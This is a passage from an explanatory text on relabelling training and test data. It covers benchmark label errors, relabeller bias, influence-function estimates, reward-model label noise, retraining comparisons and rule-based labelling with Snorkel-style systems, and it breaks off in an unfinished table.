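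Jin and colleagues first had an AI system based on OpenAI's o3 check each label by running queries on the database. It flagged 274 of the 498 examples in the BIRD Mini-Dev test, and people confirmed errors in 228 of these (83%). In the Spider 2.0-Snow test, people confirmed errors in 70 of the 79 flagged examples (89%). After adding errors that people had found by other means, Jin and colleagues put the error rates at 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow. In one example, a labeller had treated "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten. In another, the query had latitude and longitude swapped.

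These rates include more than strict label errors. Almost 30% of the faulty examples in BIRD Mini-Dev had an ambiguous question, such as one that asked for a doctor's diagnosis when two tables contained a diagnosis. For some of those questions, the stored answer may have been based on a defensible reading.

The researchers then took 100 random examples from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh, and some systems moved nine places. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

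The sample's small size doesn't explain most of the change in ranking, because the 100 uncorrected examples ranked the systems much as the full development set did, with a correlation of 0.85. Still, in a sample this small, minor changes can reorder systems with similar scores. Besides correcting labels, the researchers reworded 19 questions and changed the background information in 17 examples, so the systems were partly answering different questions. They also revised each example in up to three rounds until the AI reviewer agreed, which could favour systems that reason like the reviewer.

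Guo found a much smaller effect in November 2026. The test used the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, and 32% of them had no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo scored 103 models using only the classes that people had found in each image, the top ten moved by at most two places, and the correlation with the old ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.93. Kendall's tau usually gives lower values than the coefficient in the SQL study, so the choice of coefficient does not explain the contrast.

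The SQL study had more wrong labels, far fewer test items and fewer systems, all of which could contribute to the difference. Another likely reason is that some of its wrong labels favoured particular systems, whereas errors that lower every system's score equally don't change their order. In five of the examples that CHESS gained from relabelling, the labeller had forgotten to count each entry only once, so CHESS had been marked wrong for doing it correctly. Another system had made the same mistake as the labeller on two of these examples and lost the points for both when the labels changed.

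Penquitt and colleagues describe how systems rank on their four datasets as largely stable, but KITTI, a set of street scenes, is an exception. After relabelling, a system trained on KITTI's original labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3 points, while Grounding DINO, a general-purpose system, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and went from fourth place to first. The original labellers had deliberately left some regions unlabelled and the new ones labelled them, so much of the change came from a new rule about what to label rather than from correcting mistakes.

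The way a team selects items to recheck can also favour some systems. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, GPT-4 rose from third place to first after the corrections. But the researchers had rechecked only items where a group of models that included GPT-4 disagreed with the label, so every correction changed a label to that group's answer. GPT-4 may well deserve first place, but to show this the team would also have to recheck a random sample of the items where the models and the labels agreed.

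### How visible suggestions sway relabellers

People who are unsure tend to accept an answer that is already on the screen. Penquitt and colleagues measured this by asking people to choose the class of an object either with or without a suggested class. When the suggestion was visible, the average share who chose it was 16.8 percentage points higher for kitchen objects in COCO and 7.0 points higher in Pascal VOC, another set of everyday images. It was no higher in KITTI, probably because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart than bowls and cups. The suggestions came from an earlier labeller, and the effect might be stronger or weaker if people knew that a suggestion came from a model.

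The researchers used the answers given without suggestions to adjust the rest, which reduced the effect for kitchen objects to 7.2 points.

A suggestion can improve the labels if it is right more often than the relabeller would be without it. Suppose a relabeller is sure about 70 of 100 comments and gets 65 of them right, then guesses the other 30 and gets 15 right. Accepting a model's answers on those 30 instead would raise $q$ from 0.80 to 0.86 if the model got 21 right, but lower it to 0.74 if the model got only 9 right. The model's overall accuracy doesn't help much to predict which will happen, because the comments that confuse people may also confuse the model.

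If a model suggests labels that are later used to test it, those labels are no longer an independent check, even if the suggestions are good. Hiding where each answer came from, as the ImageNet team did, stops people from deferring to an answer because a model gave it, but they may still prefer the listed answers to one that isn't listed.

The safest procedure is for relabellers to answer before they see the suggestion, and for the team to keep both answers. If this is too slow, the team can hide the suggestions on a random tenth of the items and compare the results. It can also include some suggestions it knows are wrong and count how often relabellers accept them.

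### Checking the result

The old label can also influence relabellers, so they shouldn't see it until they have answered. They shouldn't know which comments may be mislabelled either, since someone who expects half the labels to be wrong may find too many errors. The easiest way to prevent this is to mix the selected comments with a control batch picked at random.

The control batch also reveals careless relabelling that can go unnoticed in the selected comments. When half of the selected labels are wrong, a relabeller changes half of the selected labels whether $q$ is 0.9 or 0.7, because $0.5q + 0.5(1-q)$ is always 0.5. In a random batch with 8% wrong labels, the relabeller changes about 16% of the labels if $q$ is 0.9 and 33% if $q$ is 0.7. Even at 0.9, more than half of the changes in that batch are mistakes, so the team should check them again before copying any into the dataset.

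A second person should then relabel a sample without seeing the first person's answers. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues initially agreed on only 75.7% of the items they both labelled, and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. Nobody would have found those disagreements with only one expert. If the second person disagrees on 5 of 50 comments, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 4% to 21%, so a sample of 50 is enough to detect serious problems but not to confirm that the work is excellent.

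The team should check labels that were already right as well as those it corrected. Penquitt and colleagues reviewed samples of their finished data and found that relabelling had at least halved the share of missing objects but had not reduced the share of objects with the wrong class. The wrong-class share was 1.4–3.9% in the original datasets and 3.0–4.4% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The net-correction formula explains why there was so little to gain. When $f$ is 1.4%, relabelling every object helps only if more than 98.6% of the new labels are right.

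Finally, the team should keep the old label, the new label and the reason for each change. The invented entries below show how the forum's log might look.

| Comment | Old label | New label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88, B's label | harmful | not harmful | B pressed the wrong key and withdrew the label |
| 412, majority label | harmful | not harmful | "Goblin" is a type of character, and version 2 allows friendly teasing |
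| 640, C's label | harmful | harmful, kept | C draws the line in a different place, and version 2 doesn't settle it |

With such a log, the team can count the first change as a corrected slip, find every other comment affected by the second, and leave the third alone until they have improved the guideline. For items like comment 640, Sheng and colleagues describe a way to avoid choosing one label. The training file can contain a copy of the comment for each label, weighted by how many people gave it. Because the log keeps the old label, the team can also restore it if a correction turns out to be wrong.

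The same records show when to stop. As the team works down its list of suspicious comments, $f$ falls, and the relabeller changes fewer labels in each batch. If $c$ is the share that the relabeller changes, then for labels with two options

$$f = \frac{c - (1-q)}{2q - 1}.$$

If $q$ is 0.9 and the relabeller changes 18% of a batch, $f$ is 10% and relabelling introduces as many errors as it fixes. The team should stop before the change rate falls that low, or find a better relabeller, even though many labels are still changing.

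## Tracing what changed labels do to the model

A log of corrections records which labels a team changed, but not how the changes affected the trained model. One way to find out is to train the same kind of model on different labels for the same items and compare the results. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) did this in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, using labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant labelled the same 60 cases on a five-point scale, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). They saw each patient's heart rate, blood pressure, two oxygen measurements and the doses of two drugs.

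The team trained one classifier on each consultant's labels and applied all 11 to 2,600 cases from a Swiss hospital. Kappa between pairs of classifiers averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, so a patient's rating depended heavily on the choice of classifier. Agreement was slightly higher for patients who died within the next hour (0.28) than for those who left intensive care alive (0.21).

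The team also looked for a best expert whose labels a project could adopt. The data were anonymous and didn't show which consultants were senior, so instead the team measured how well each classifier reproduced its own consultant's labels on cases held out of training, and compared this with the classifier's accuracy on the Swiss cases. The correlation was 0.51, which Sylolypavan and colleagues take as a sign that there may be no "super expert". This is weak evidence, because with only 11 classifiers the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.85. A consultant whose labels are easy to reproduce also isn't necessarily a good judge, since someone who rated every patient C would be perfectly predictable.

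A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants got 25.4% of the Swiss cases right. Another got 43.8% right after training on the majority vote of only the consultants with "learnable" labels, meaning that their classifiers had scored above 0.7 on the held-back cases. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking learnability before taking a vote.

Both classifiers did worse than one that always answered A, which would have scored 50%. Only A was correct for the half of the Swiss patients who were about to leave intensive care, and only E for the half who were about to die. The consultants with learnable labels included the two whose classifiers correctly predicted the most discharges, so their advantage may partly reflect a greater readiness to use A. A later, more lenient test also counted an average rating in the middle of the scale as predicting a discharge,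 and the learnable labels then had only a slight advantage.

### How much 60 cases can explain

All 11 classifiers learned from the same patients, so their disagreements can't come from differences between patients. But with only 60 cases, a few labels can determine how a classifier behaves. One consultant gave an E to one patient (1.7% of the cases), while another gave it to six. If the first consultant had rated a different random 60 patients in the same way, there would have been a 36% chance of no E at all ($(59/60)^{60} \approx 0.36$), which would have left the resulting classifier unable to predict a death.

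A rough calculation shows how much disagreement such small samples could cause. The classifiers reproduced their own consultants' held-back labels in 50% to 77% of cases. Suppose that a single consultant labelled 11 different sets of 60 patients, and that each resulting classifier gave the consultant's label to 64% of new patients. If the classifiers erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the other four labels, two of them would agree on

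$$0.64^2 + \frac{0.36^2}{4} \approx 44\%$$

of patients. With five equally common labels, chance agreement is 20%, so kappa would be 0.30. That is close to the measured 0.255, although only one consultant was involved.

This is an extreme case, because the real classifiers learned from the same patients and probably shared many errors. The small sample could account for anything from very little to most of the disagreement, and Sylolypavan and colleagues report no control to narrow this down. They got similar results with other kinds of classifier, but trained those on the same 60 cases. As a control, each consultant could label the cases twice, with a classifier trained on each set of labels. If one consultant's two classifiers disagreed as much as those of two different consultants, differences of opinion would explain little of the disagreement. The team names the small training set as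 a possible reason for the classifiers' poor performance, and plans to study how consistent individual consultants are.

A much larger dataset gave a different result. In *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, Avram, Shwartz and colleagues (2026) used 3,883 scans labelled by graders in Jerusalem to train a model to detect a type of retinal damage. On 200 scans from Houston, the Jerusalem graders and a separate group of graders agreed with a kappa of 0.65. The model's agreement with the two groups was almost identical, at 0.57 and 0.56, so training on the Jerusalem graders' labels didn't noticeably bring it closer to their judgements, though a test on 200 scans could have missed a moderate difference. The size of the dataset may not be the only reason this result differs from the one in Glasgow. The task was also easier to standardise,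 since graders answered a yes-or-no question using published definitions.

### Why equal changes have unequal effects

The effect of changing a label depends on the rest of the data. A straight line shows this exactly. Suppose there are five training points at $x$ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, each with a number as its label, and we fit the line with the smallest total squared error. If someone raises the label at $x_i$ by 1, the prediction at $x_*$ changes by

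$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_* - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $n$ is 5, the average $\bar{x}$ is 3.2, and the sum in the denominator is 62.8. For the prediction at 10, raising the label at 10 gives 0.2 + 6.8² ÷ 62.8 = 0.94. Raising the label at 3 gives 0.2 + 6.8 × (−0.2) ÷ 62.8 = 0.18.

| Label raised by 1 at | Change in the prediction at 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 |
| 1 | −0.04 |
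| 2 | +0.07 |
| 3 | +0.18 |
| 10 | +0.94 |

The point at 10 has no near neighbours, so the line follows its label almost completely. With four more points at 10, changing one label there would move the prediction by only 0.20. The formula doesn't include the labels, so a wrong label at 10 has as much effect as a right one.

The same calculation works with any number of input features. Lee (2022) explains in a lecture on influence that the vector of predictions is $X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$, where $X$ holds the features and $Y$ the labels. The matrix multiplying $Y$ shows how much each label contributes to each prediction.

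Changing the label on forum comment 412 will probably affect the model much more if no other training comment contains "goblin" than if 40 others do.

### Estimating the effect of one label

Most models have no exact formula like this, and retraining after each change would take too long. *Influence functions*, an older statistical method, estimate the effect of a changed label from the trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

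Write $z$ for a training item with its old label and $z'$ for the same item with its new one. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model does on an item, and is high when the model gives the item's label a low probability. The estimated change in the loss on a test item $t$ is

$$\Delta L(t) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(t)^\top H^{-1} \left[\nabla L(z') - \nabla L(z)\right].$$

- The bracket describes how the new label changes the item's pull on the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
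- $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves when the parameters change. Its inverse turns the pull into an actual shift. Parameters that the other training items hold firmly in place will shift only a little.
- $\nabla L(t)$ describes how sensitive the loss on the test item is to each parameter.
- Dividing by $n$ reflects that this is one training item among $n$.

A positive result means the new label would make the model worse on the test item. In the straight-line example, applying the same method to the prediction instead of the loss gives exactly 0.94 and 0.18.

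The formula also shows why changing a label can matter much more than deleting the item. Suppose a logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, gives a comment's stored label, "harmful", a probability of 97%. The comment's pull towards "harmful" is then proportional to 0.03, and deleting the comment removes only this pull. Changing the label to "not harmful" removes it too, but also adds a pull of 0.97 in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1, about 33 times the effect of deletion.

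The estimate assumes that training has reached the lowest possible average loss and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Logistic regression can meet both assumptions. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on such a model for handwritten digits, using the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image. They removed each image in turn, retrained the model and found that the estimates closely matched the real changes.

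### Where the estimate fails

Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Their loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the estimates were often a poor match for retraining from scratch, and traced the gap to five causes:

- The estimate describes a small shift in the existing model, whereas retraining from scratch may lead to a different low point.
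- To make the calculation possible, researchers add a damping term, which keeps the estimated new model close to the old one.
- If the original training stopped early, part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the altered item.
- The estimate treats a curved response as a straight line.
- For large models, researchers can only solve the equations approximately.

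The first three causes accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates accurately describe how the existing model would change if it no longer had to fit one item but kept its other predictions much the same. The estimates can help a team find suspicious labels, but they don't predict what the next full training run will produce.

Training is also partly random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that the same dataset produces a different model on each run, because the starting values and the order of the data vary. This variation easily hides the effect of a single item, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes such effects as very noisy. Some items mainly affect how much the runs differ. In one small example, removing a point shifted the average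 prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

The most recent test on language models is *Under the Influence* (November 2026). Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained one small language model with sentences that had a certain feature, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and another with all those sentences removed, to check that the model had learned the feature from them. They then tested whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the feature, and the results varied with the feature, the size of the model and the method.

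These experiments used ordinary training text rather than labels, but the same problem could arise when ranking labels by influence. The top-ranked label may not have caused the behaviour a team is investigating, because an item can rank highly for sharing something else with the test item, such as its wording.

### The fewest labels that would flip a prediction

A user whose comment the forum has hidden might ask how many training labels would have to change for the classifier to let it through. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, developed an algorithm for this:

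1. Use an influence function to estimate how much changing each training label would move the predicted probability.
2. Rank the labels, starting with those that would push it furthest towards the other answer.
3. Add up the estimates until the total takes the probability across the threshold, usually 50%.

Suppose the classifier gives the comment a 70% probability of being harmful, and the three largest estimates are −8, −7 and −6 percentage points. Changing all three labels should reduce the probability to 49%, so the set has three labels.

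Yang and colleagues tested logistic regression on one dataset of loan customers and four datasets of texts. They represented the texts either by word counts or by numbers from the language model BERT, and the results were similar. The table gives the results for the loan data and for the texts represented by word counts.

| Dataset | Test items with a set found | Test items flipped after retraining | Sets that worked |
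|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 61% | 49% | 80% |
| Film reviews | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 77% | 40% | 52% |
| Hate speech | 99% | 87% | 87% |
| Tweets | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The sets often contained less than 2% of the training labels, which is about 190 labels in the hate speech data and would be 14 of the forum's 700. For essays, the algorithm found no set for almost a quarter of the test items, and only about half of the sets it did find worked. The paper's table therefore contradicts the claim in its abstract that changing fewer than 2% of labels can "always" flip a prediction. Adding up separate estimates also ignores how labels interact, so a set that works may not be the smallest possible.

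A small set doesn't show that the labels in it are wrong, because the algorithm selects them only for their effect on one prediction. In one demonstration, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 1,000 training items. The classifier then marked "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech, and the algorithm identified a single training item, "TRUTH NO LIE.", that would reverse this prediction if relabelled. That item was one of the 1,000 mislabelled ones, but the two texts have so little in common that a person would probably not have found the cause without the algorithm.

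The size of the sets can also reveal damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels from zero to 30%, the sets became clearly smaller while accuracy barely changed. Some predictions depended on very few labels even though the model was confident about them.

The contents of a flipping set can help to explain why a model treats groups unequally. The researchers gave 40% of the loan customers an arbitrary tag, then changed the labels of 90% of the creditworthy customers with that tag to "default". When the model misclassified a tagged customer, an average of 60% of the labels in the flipping set came from this biased group. For other misclassified customers, the share was 23%.

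### Preference labels that mislead a reward model

Influence functions can also score preference labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations. They estimated how much each training label raised or lowered the model's loss on a separate set of trusted pairs, and treated labels that raised it as suspect.

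To test this, the researchers flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer reply, and used trusted pairs in which the better reply was also concise. Given one flipped and one unflipped label, the method ranked the flipped one as more suspect 80% of the time, or 71% when labels were flipped to favour flattery. Other scoring methods reached about 60%.

They then applied the method to the original labels and had people check the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones.

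| Pairs checked | Label wrong | Label right | Replies equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

People still need to review the suspect labels before changing any, since 38 of them were right. The trusted pairs determine which labels the method flags. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but when the team took them from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the method's success at picking out labels that favoured long replies fell from 80% to 62%. If the trusted pairs reward concise replies, the method will also flag labellers who sincerely want more detail.

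Better labels don't necessarily make the model much better. In a simulation, Min and colleagues used influence scores to move an artificial labeller's priorities closer to an expert's. Agreement with the expert's labels rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

### How much damage wrong preferences do

Nobody knows how many of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are wrong. Min and colleagues found 13 wrong labels in 100 random pairs, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% are "noisy". The gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100, so the two papers probably differ in how much label variation they count as error.

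Labellers may not notice a wrong record of their own choices either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot replies and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the screen presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected in only 18 of 200 cases. In 42 cases they justified the rejected reply with details from it, but in 69 their reasons still matched the original choice. So some people remembered what they had liked without noticing the swap, or noticed but didn't object. Either way, a team can't rely on labellers to report a wrong label.

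Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. He flipped between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels and trained 56 models of two sizes, repeating each condition three or five times. The table shows the results for the smaller models, which have 86 million parameters.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in points | Test pairs on which the preferred reply changed |
|---|---|---|
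| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but the model's preferred reply changed in more than a tenth of the test pairs. Each change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are ordinary variation, since two models trained on the same labels would also disagree on some pairs.

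The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies was a more sensitive measure. It halved in the smaller model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and in the larger one, which has 2 billion parameters, when 33% were. When half of the labels were flipped, they carried no information about which reply people preferred, but the smaller model still tended to score longer replies higher.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences changed the preferred reply on 40% of test pairs, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest differences changed it on 23%. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from close pairs. People are also least consistent on close pairs, so experiments that flip labels at random may underestimate the harm. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that most methods of correcting for wrong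 labels assume the same error rate for every pair, whereas real error rates vary.

Some experiments seem to show much less damage because they use random labels instead of flipped ones. A random label is still right about half the time, so making half of the labels random is roughly like flipping a quarter of them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3% on a standard test after training on the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter of them were random and 75.7% when half were.

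Wrong preference labels can also affect which replies a language model gives. Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 requests, used each reward model to pick the best reply, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on unflipped labels. Picks by a reward model that was also trained on unflipped labels scored 0.335 higher than replies taken at random, but picks by one trained with half its labels flipped scored practically no higher. Every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of replies grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. However, the scores used to compare the picks also came from a model, and choosing among finished replies is simpler than training a language model on them.

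Actual training may do more harm, because *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that it amplifies the reward model's errors. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference labels, but *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that with this method, accuracy and reply quality fell quickly as the share of flipped labels rose.

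Errors in labels that mark an answer as right or wrong cause similar problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that language models trained on mathematics problems lost accuracy steadily as the share of wrong answers in the training data rose. Even a share of 20% to 30% caused a measurable loss, and none of the improved training methods tested came close to making up for the bad data.

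### Training again with the old and new labels

The most direct test is to train the model several times with the old labels and several times with the new ones. Apart from the labels, the runs differ only in their random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in each run. The team scores all the models on one test set, with labels checked independently of the relabelling. Otherwise, a higher score might only mean that the test had changed, as it did with the corrected ImageNet labels.

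Suppose the forum team trains ten classifiers with each set of labels. On the 300 test comments, the old labels give an average accuracy of 88% and the new ones 89%, and within each group the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points. The standard error of the difference is

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{10}} \approx 0.36,$$

so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.25 to 1.75 points. If the team had trained only one classifier with each set, a one-point difference could easily have been chance. The tiny gains from the late labels in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues would similarly be hard to interpret without knowing how much the runs vary.

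Detecting a small effect takes many training runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ when the standard deviation between runs is $s$, a team needs roughly $16(s/\delta)^2$ runs with each set of labels. If $s$ is 0.8 points, that means about 10 runs per set to detect a difference of one point and 256 to detect a difference of 0.2 points. Retraining is therefore rarely a practical way to measure the effect of a single label.

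The average can also hide changes in opposite directions. These invented results show what the forum's one-point gain might consist of.

| Test comments | Right with the old labels | Right with the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 jokes in game slang | 18 | 26 |
| 20 threats | 17 | 12 |
| 250 others | 229 | 229 |
| All 300 | 264 | 267 |

The relabelling fixed most of the problem with jokes, but the classifier now misses five more threats, so the forum might reasonably prefer the old labels. To find out why it misses more threats, the team can use the reasons for the corrections recorded in its log. For example, it could train another ten classifiers with every correction except those for friendly teasing.

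The team should choose the subgroups before seeing the results. If it checks 20 unaffected groups at the usual 5% threshold, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have changed. More training runs can't make up for a small test set. The fall from 17 threats to 12 might appear in every run and still not be typical of threats in general, so the team would need to collect more threats for the test set.

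If the labels train a reward model, the test should also cover the system that the reward model trains. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated robots in *PrefMoE*. They trained reward models on the choices of 100 labellers, in some cases with up to 30% of the labels flipped. They then used the reward models' scores to train the robots, measured how well the robots moved, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

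### When repeated training costs too much

The forum can probably train 20 small classifiers in an afternoon. Training a large language model 20 times would cost £20 million if each run cost £1 million. A developer can reduce this cost by starting each run from the same earlier version of the model and repeating only the last stage of training, in which the model learns from the changed labels. The other options are even cheaper, but each can miss some effects of the changed labels.

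| Cheaper test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Compare the accuracy of one old and one new model | Changes that cancel out, and whether the difference is chance |
| Compare one old and one new model item by item | Whether the labels or the seed caused the changes |
| Estimate influence without retraining | How the labels interact, and what training from scratch would produce |
| Repeat the test with a smaller model | Differences in how large models respond |

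Wu's results illustrate several of these limits. Comparing groups of five models detected the change even when only 10% of labels were flipped. Comparing single models item by item detected it in only 64% of cases at 10%, but in every case at 20%. Even when two single models differ, that doesn't show that the labels caused the difference. Wu's two sizes of model also tolerated very different shares of wrong labels, so a result from a small model may be wrong for a large one.

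Influence estimates take much less computing time than repeated training. After training, Min and colleagues needed about 11 hours to process 100,000 preference pairs, and could then compute the influence scores in 92 seconds. A developer could use these scores to choose which groups of labels to test by retraining.

A team that can train only three models should train two of them on the old labels, with different seeds. The number of comments on which those two models disagree shows how much predictions can change with the seed alone. If the model trained on the new labels disagrees with each of them on about as many comments, the team has no evidence that the relabelling had any effect.

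## Writing rules instead of relabelling by hand

After someone has relabelled comments one by one, the team has to work out what the changes have in common. The team could instead begin by writing a *labelling rule*, which is a condition and the label that every item meeting it should get. A program then changes the labels.

Alkan and colleagues argue that writing rules instead of relabelling by hand makes changes easier to check. When people relabel by hand, others often can't see how much the relabellers knew or how the new labels will affect the model. The people responsible for a system can read a set of rules and agree on it, which may be easier than getting many labellers to share one view. They made this argument in a discussion at the end of their paper and did not test it.

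### Forty comments and one rule

Suppose 40 of the forum's 1,000 comments contain the word "goblin", and the file lists all 40 as harmful because two of the three labellers have never played the game. A moderator who plays it could relabel the 40 comments by hand, or write a rule that labels any comment containing "goblin" as "not harmful".

| What a reviewer might ask | 40 labels changed by hand | The goblin rule |
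|---|---|---|
| Which comments changed? | Compare the old and new files | Run the rule and list them |
| Why did they change? | Unknown, unless someone logged a reason | Read the condition |
| Did the moderator miss any similar comments? | Search for them | None that contain the word |
| Does the change contradict another decision? | Compare comments by eye | List the comments that two rules label differently |
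| What label should a new comment get? | Guess from the examples | Apply the rule |
| Who decided, and what did they know? | Unknown, unless someone recorded it | Unknown, unless someone recorded it |
| Did anyone read every comment? | Yes, if the moderator did the job properly | Not necessarily |

The last row matters if, for example, 37 of the 40 comments are jokes and three are threats, such as "I know where you live, goblin". The rule gets the jokes right and the threats wrong. A relabeller with 90% accuracy would make about four mistakes, one more than the rule, but would have only about one chance in a thousand of missing all three threats. A reviewer who reads ten of the comments at random has a 41% chance of seeing none of the threats, so reading the rule and a few examples isn't enough.

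If the team already has a rule that labels comments containing "where you live" as harmful, a program can list the three comments on which the two rules conflict. The team can then add an exception to the goblin rule for threats, and all 40 labels will be right. If the moderator had changed the labels by hand and overlooked the threats, the team would have found the mistakes only if somebody noticed them.

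The advantage is smaller if the team keeps a good log. For comment 412, the team logged that "goblin" is a type of character and that version 2 allows friendly teasing, which is already most of a rule. Turning that reason into a condition that a program can run mainly lets the team find every other comment it applies to.

### Rules that vote

Most useful rules are wrong some of the time, so several systems treat them as votes. The best known is Snorkel, which works roughly as follows:

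1. People write *labelling functions*, short programs that each give an item a label or abstain.
2. The system runs all of them on a large set of unlabelled items.
3. A statistical model estimates how accurate each function is and which functions tend to err together, using their agreements and disagreements.
4. The system combines the votes into a probability for each label, and developers train the final model on these probabilities.

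Suppose the goblin rule is right 90% of the time when it assigns a label, and a second rule, which marks phrases such as "back to your cave" as harmful, is right 70% of the time. They disagree on comment 412. If both labels were equally likely beforehand and the rules err independently, the Dawid–Skene calculation gives "not harmful" a probability of 79%.

Rules can all miss the same cases, just as labellers can all make the same misreading. Combining the rules' votes also makes the labels harder to audit. Anyone can read the two rules, but the 79% depends on accuracies that a model estimated. Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, note that combining votes this way makes it hard to see which rule caused a wrong label.

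### Judging rules or judging items

Writing good rules from scratch is difficult, so a system can propose them and ask an expert to accept or reject each one. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) tests whether this uses an expert's time better than labelling items. Its system, INTERVAL, picks an item the current model is unsure about and asks the expert for its label. It then looks for rules that would give the item that label, cover at least 100 unlabelled items and are at least 75% correct on the items labelled so far. The expert accepts or rejects the best of these rules, and the model learns from both the item labels and the rule judgements.

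In one example, a news report about India's prime minister belonged under "World". The system proposed a rule that any article containing "prime minister" belongs there, and the expert accepted it. A rule based on the word "international" failed because the word is also common in business news.

The researchers ran the system on six text datasets, starting with 20 labelled items per category. The table shows the average F1 score of the trained models. A model trained on all the available labels scored 88.0.

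| Number of judgements | Items only | Items and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| 50 | 73.9 | 81.1 |
| 100 | 76.1 | 82.8 |
| 250 | 79.9 | 86.2 |

Ten judgements on a mixture of items and rules helped as much as 100 on items alone. With 100 judgements each, using only rules did worse than the mixture, scoring 78.2.

These figures assume that judging a rule takes no longer than labelling an item. Karamanolakis and colleagues calculated how much longer it could take before the advantage disappeared. The limit averaged 5.2 times as long, ranging from twice as long for sorting questions by type to nine times as long for restaurant and business reviews.

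However, no real experts took part. The simulated expert checked each rule against the true labels and accepted it if it was right on more than a set share of the items it covered. A person would have to estimate that share, perhaps by reading some of the items. Reading and labelling ten of them for every rule would exceed the limit on all six datasets. An expert may be able to reject "international" at a glance, but the study doesn't show how often such quick judgements are right.

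The researchers also compared more than 1,000 combinations of rules and models on each dataset. Precision, the share of a rule set's labels that are right, predicted the trained model's performance better than coverage did. Better labels overall didn't always produce a better model. On a set of YouTube comments, some rule sets with an F1 score below 0.2 produced models that scored above 0.8, probably because they labelled few comments but got most of those right. A rule that skips doubtful items may therefore be more useful than a broad one.

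### Repairing rules

A rule that is mostly right may only need an exception. Li and colleagues' system, RuleCleaner, uses a small number of items with known labels to find such exceptions. One of their rules marks a product review as positive if it contains "star" or "stars", which works for "five stars" but fails for "one star".

RuleCleaner first calculates the smallest number of votes that must change for the rules to be accurate enough on the known items. It then adds conditions to each rule until it gives the required votes, choosing at each step the word that best separates items needing different labels. For the star rule, it added a check for the word "one", which makes the vote negative. That fixes "one star", but the rule would presumably also vote negative on "one of the best, five stars".

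The repairs raised the accuracy of Snorkel's labels on eight of nine datasets, whether the rules came from an automatic tool or a language model. Before the repairs, one of the language model's rules marked text messages as legitimate if they contained words such as "call" or "message", which are common in spam. Li and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the votes.

| Method of combining votes | Average accuracy before repair | After repair |
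|---|---|---|
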